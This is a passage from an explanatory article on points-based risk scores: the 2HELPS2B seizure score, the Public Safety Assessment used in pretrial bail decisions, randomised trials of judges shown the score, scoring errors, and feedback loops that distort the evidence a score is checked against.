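|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 1 | 12 hours | 27.6 hours | 22.0 hours |
| 2 | 24 hours | 30.8 hours | 26.0 hours |

Monitoring time fell at every total, but patients with a total of 0 still spent 15 hours longer on the EEG than recommended for that score. The paper reports a reduction of 22.5%, which matches the fall from December (28 hours) to February (21.7 hours), the lowest month. The average for all patients with totals up to 2 fell from 26.6 to 22.6 hours, or 15%. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes could explain part of the reduction.

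Some of the long recordings were probably justified. Most patients with low totals who had an EEG for more than 24 hours were in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, and their doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge their chance of recovery, which the score does not measure.

Seizures were recorded in 18 adults, none of them among the 101 patients with totals of 2 or less. The score's own risk table predicts about 16 seizures among those 101 patients. They may have been at unusually low risk, or the specialists may have known about the seizures when they entered the totals.

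#### Shorter recordings in Taiwan

The score also seems to work on routine EEGs of 20 to 30 minutes, which more hospitals can afford. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 644 such recordings from a Taiwanese hospital. No patient with a total of 0 had a seizure in the next 24 hours, compared with 12% of patients with a total of 1 and all five patients with a total of 4 or more.

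A cut-off of 2 best balanced hits and false alarms, but it missed 26 of the 86 recordings that were followed by a seizure. All 26 had a total of 1. Hsiao and colleagues suggest using a cut-off of 1 to decide who needs closer monitoring and 2 to decide who gets preventive drugs.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives judges three risk scores for a person who has been arrested and is awaiting trial. They cover missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Dozens of American jurisdictions use it. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out how the points work:

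| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | | 2 | |
| Current offence is violent | | | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and aged 20 or under | | | 1 more |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | | 1 | |
| Prior felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
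| Missed court dates in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | |
| Missed court date longer ago | 1 | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | 2 | |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Software converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6. The third becomes a flag, which appears at 4 points or more. The flag is equivalent to a short rule with three cases:

- If the current offence is violent and the person is 20 or under, a pending charge or any prior conviction is enough.
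- If the current offence is violent and the person is over 20, the flag needs a prior violent conviction, or a pending charge together with any prior conviction.
- If the current offence is not violent, the flag needs a pending charge and at least three prior violent convictions.

The rule makes it easy to see that a 20-year-old whose current charge is violent gets the flag for a single old misdemeanour conviction, while a 21-year-old with the same charge and record does not.

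A local formula, the Decision Making Framework, then combines the three scores with other information into a recommendation. The PSA's points are the same everywhere, but two counties can give different advice about the same person.

### Judges with and without the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the PSA for every case, and a near-random half of the cases reached the judge with the PSA attached. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a similar trial in four Utah counties with 9,855 cases. In both trials the judge could release a person without bail or require cash bail, and judges in Utah could also keep the person in jail. The table gives shares of all cases:

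| | Dane, PSA hidden | Dane, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not released without bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

Showing judges the PSA moved their decisions towards its recommendation by about six percentage points in both places. In Dane County this changed who got cash bail but not how many people did. In Utah, where judges had been much harsher than the recommendations, release without bail became more common.

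Judges who had the PSA went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and about half in Utah. Whether they were more lenient or more cautious than the recommendation depended on the place, so overriding cannot be a fixed habit of leniency or caution. It depends at least partly on how the local formula compares with the local judges.

#### Whether the decisions were better

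Ben-Michael and colleagues count a judge's decision as correct if it requires cash bail from someone who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, or releases without cash bail someone who would not have. As in the bail data that Jung and colleagues studied, nobody can observe what people who had to post bail would have done without that requirement. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

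Random assignment avoids this problem when comparing judges with and without the PSA. Let p be the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail, which randomisation makes the same in both groups. Researchers can see the wrongly lenient decisions, because those people went free and got into trouble. The share of wrongly harsh decisions is p minus the share of people who went free and stayed out of trouble. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels p, so the difference depends only on things the researchers can see.

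That difference was close to zero. The PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. A separate analysis of the cases where the judge went against the recommendation gave no sign that the PSA helped the judge choose the right ones to override.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for that comparison. The range was still narrow enough to show that following the recommendation alone would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. This result depends partly on the outcome measured. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, and only 5% had a new violent arrest, so most of those recommendations count as errors when the outcome is violence.

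The results are also limited because they concern a recommendation for or against cash bail, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) now advises counties never to include financial conditions or detention in the local formula. The same judge also decided cases with and without the PSA, and could have applied what they learned from the PSA to the cases without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges with different exposure to the score and study how this changes the measured effect.

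### Mistakes in adding up

Early warning scores give points to vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, and nurses are supposed to call for help when the total is high. For years, nurses in most British hospitals worked out the scores on paper, at least every 12 hours for each patient. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* cites a study by Smith and Oakey, during an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, in which more than 20% of totals were wrong and staff had not worked out a total for a large share of the observations. The paper also cites evidence that error rates depend on how complex the score is.

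*SEND*, which describes an electronic replacement for the paper charts, reports that nurses make mistakes both in assigning points to vital signs and in adding the points up. *AutoPEWS* reports that audits at an American children's hospital often found totals that did not match the vital signs in the same record. Automating the calculation made the totals more accurate, and the score predicted deterioration no worse than before.

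Software removes both kinds of mistake but not earlier ones. In one experiment, staff using a handheld computer still made more errors on the ward than in a classroom. Measuring also takes longer than adding. *A smart all-in-one device to measure vital signs in admitted patients* reports that a complete score takes about six minutes, including the measurements with several devices, and that staff often enter incomplete data.

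The effect of a scoring error depends on the patient's total. With 2HELPS2B, four in five patients have a total of 0 or 1, and a one-point error changes the advised monitoring for all of them.

### Small points when software does the sum

The rules for the PSA forbid calculating it by hand, to avoid human error. 2HELPS2B was designed to be memorized, and Rudin and Ustun point out that a clinician who remembers its name remembers the whole model. But MDCalc's *2HELPS2B Score* is an online calculator, and the Texas hospitals put the score into a record template. If software adds the points anyway, decimals would make no extra work for the user.

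In the benchmark tests by Jung and colleagues, rounding the weights to small whole numbers reduced the area under the ROC curve by less than one percentage point. Small whole-number points are therefore worth keeping even if their benefits are modest, and two benefits remain when a computer calculates the score.

People can check a score for errors if its inputs and weights are public. Rudin and Ustun describe Glen Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who was refused parole because of a wrongly calculated COMPAS score and had little means of finding out how it was calculated. Every PSA report, by contrast, must list the person's result for each of the nine factors, so a defence lawyer can use the published points to redo the sum in a minute. Decimal weights would allow the same check with a calculator, so for this purpose publishing the inputs and weights matters more than keeping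 the weights to small whole numbers.

Scores also help with communication. In Texas, many of the doctors who ordered EEGs had little training in reading them, and Valaparla and colleagues found that a total with a risk and a number of hours was easier for them to use. A printed percentage would provide some of this benefit, but a small total also shows roughly how many findings are present.

The argument for few features is stronger than the argument for small points, because software cannot measure a patient's breathing or recognise a missing record. Every feature that a person must collect takes time and may be left blank.

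### Accuracy on new patients and over time

A score drifts when it loses accuracy over the years in the same place. There is better evidence on whether scores lose accuracy in new places. 2HELPS2B kept its accuracy in its six-centre test. *International evaluation of the SEIZUre Risk in Encephalitis (SEIZURE) score* reports that a different score, which predicts seizures in people with encephalitis (inflammation of the brain), did badly in Europe, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.62. An extended version reached 0.67.

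None of the 2HELPS2B studies follows the score at one hospital year by year, so they cannot show whether it drifts. Single local checks of the PSA, such as *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* (2021), which covered 15,931 people in one Florida county, cannot show this either. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research tells counties to check the PSA before or within a year of adopting it, and again every few years, but forbids them to change its points.

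A hospital or county can update a score's table of risks from its own records without changing the points. For 2HELPS2B, this would mean printing 34% instead of 27% beside a total of 2. Updating the table cannot correct how the score ranks people, however, if one of the findings no longer predicts the outcome.

### Scores that change their own evidence

Updating the table from patient records can introduce errors, because doctors' use of the score affects the outcomes recorded. Suppose that 100 patients have a total of 3 on the seizure score and that 50 of them would have a seizure without treatment. Their doctors see the total and give drugs that prevent 30 of these seizures, so only 20 patients have one. The records now show a seizure rate of 20%, although the predicted 50% was the correct risk without treatment. If the hospital lowered the printed risk to 20%, doctors might stop treating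 such patients, and the seizures would return.

Treatment did follow the findings in Taiwan. Of the cases where doctors added a drug, 67% had a total of 2 or more. The researchers calculated the totals afterwards, so the doctors were responding to the EEG and the patient, but the effect on the records is the same as if they had used the score.

A low total can distort the evidence in the opposite direction. If it leads doctors to stop the EEG after an hour, they will miss any later seizure that causes no movement, and the score will look more accurate than it is. Valaparla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such seizures. Struck and colleagues largely avoided the problem by studying patients who had at least 12 hours of EEG regardless of their score, but they still included only patients whose doctors had ordered an EEG.

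Both distortions also occur in courts. A person in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence outside, so detaining people with high scores lowers their rates of missed court dates and new offences. Repeat arrests add a third distortion, which *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) examines in the Dane County data. A person enters the data again only after another arrest, and the judge's earlier decision, which the PSA may have influenced, can affect whether that happens.

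A randomised trial can measure the effect of showing a score to a judge or doctor, but it does not turn a risk score into a guide to what would help. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four kinds: those who would avoid rearrest with or without cash bail, those who would avoid it only with bail, those who would avoid it only without bail, and those who would be rearrested either way. A perfect score for the risk of rearrest after release without bail would give the second and fourth kinds the same high total, although bail helps only the second. It would give the first and third the same low total, so the judge could not tell from it that bail would harm the third.

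Imai and colleagues propose scores that weigh the outcomes under each possible decision, but they do not build one. Evaluating decisions this way also requires assuming that the judge's choice depended on nothing outside the case file. This is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from documents without a hearing and the researchers obtained those documents. It would be much harder to defend in a hospital, where a doctor can see the patient.
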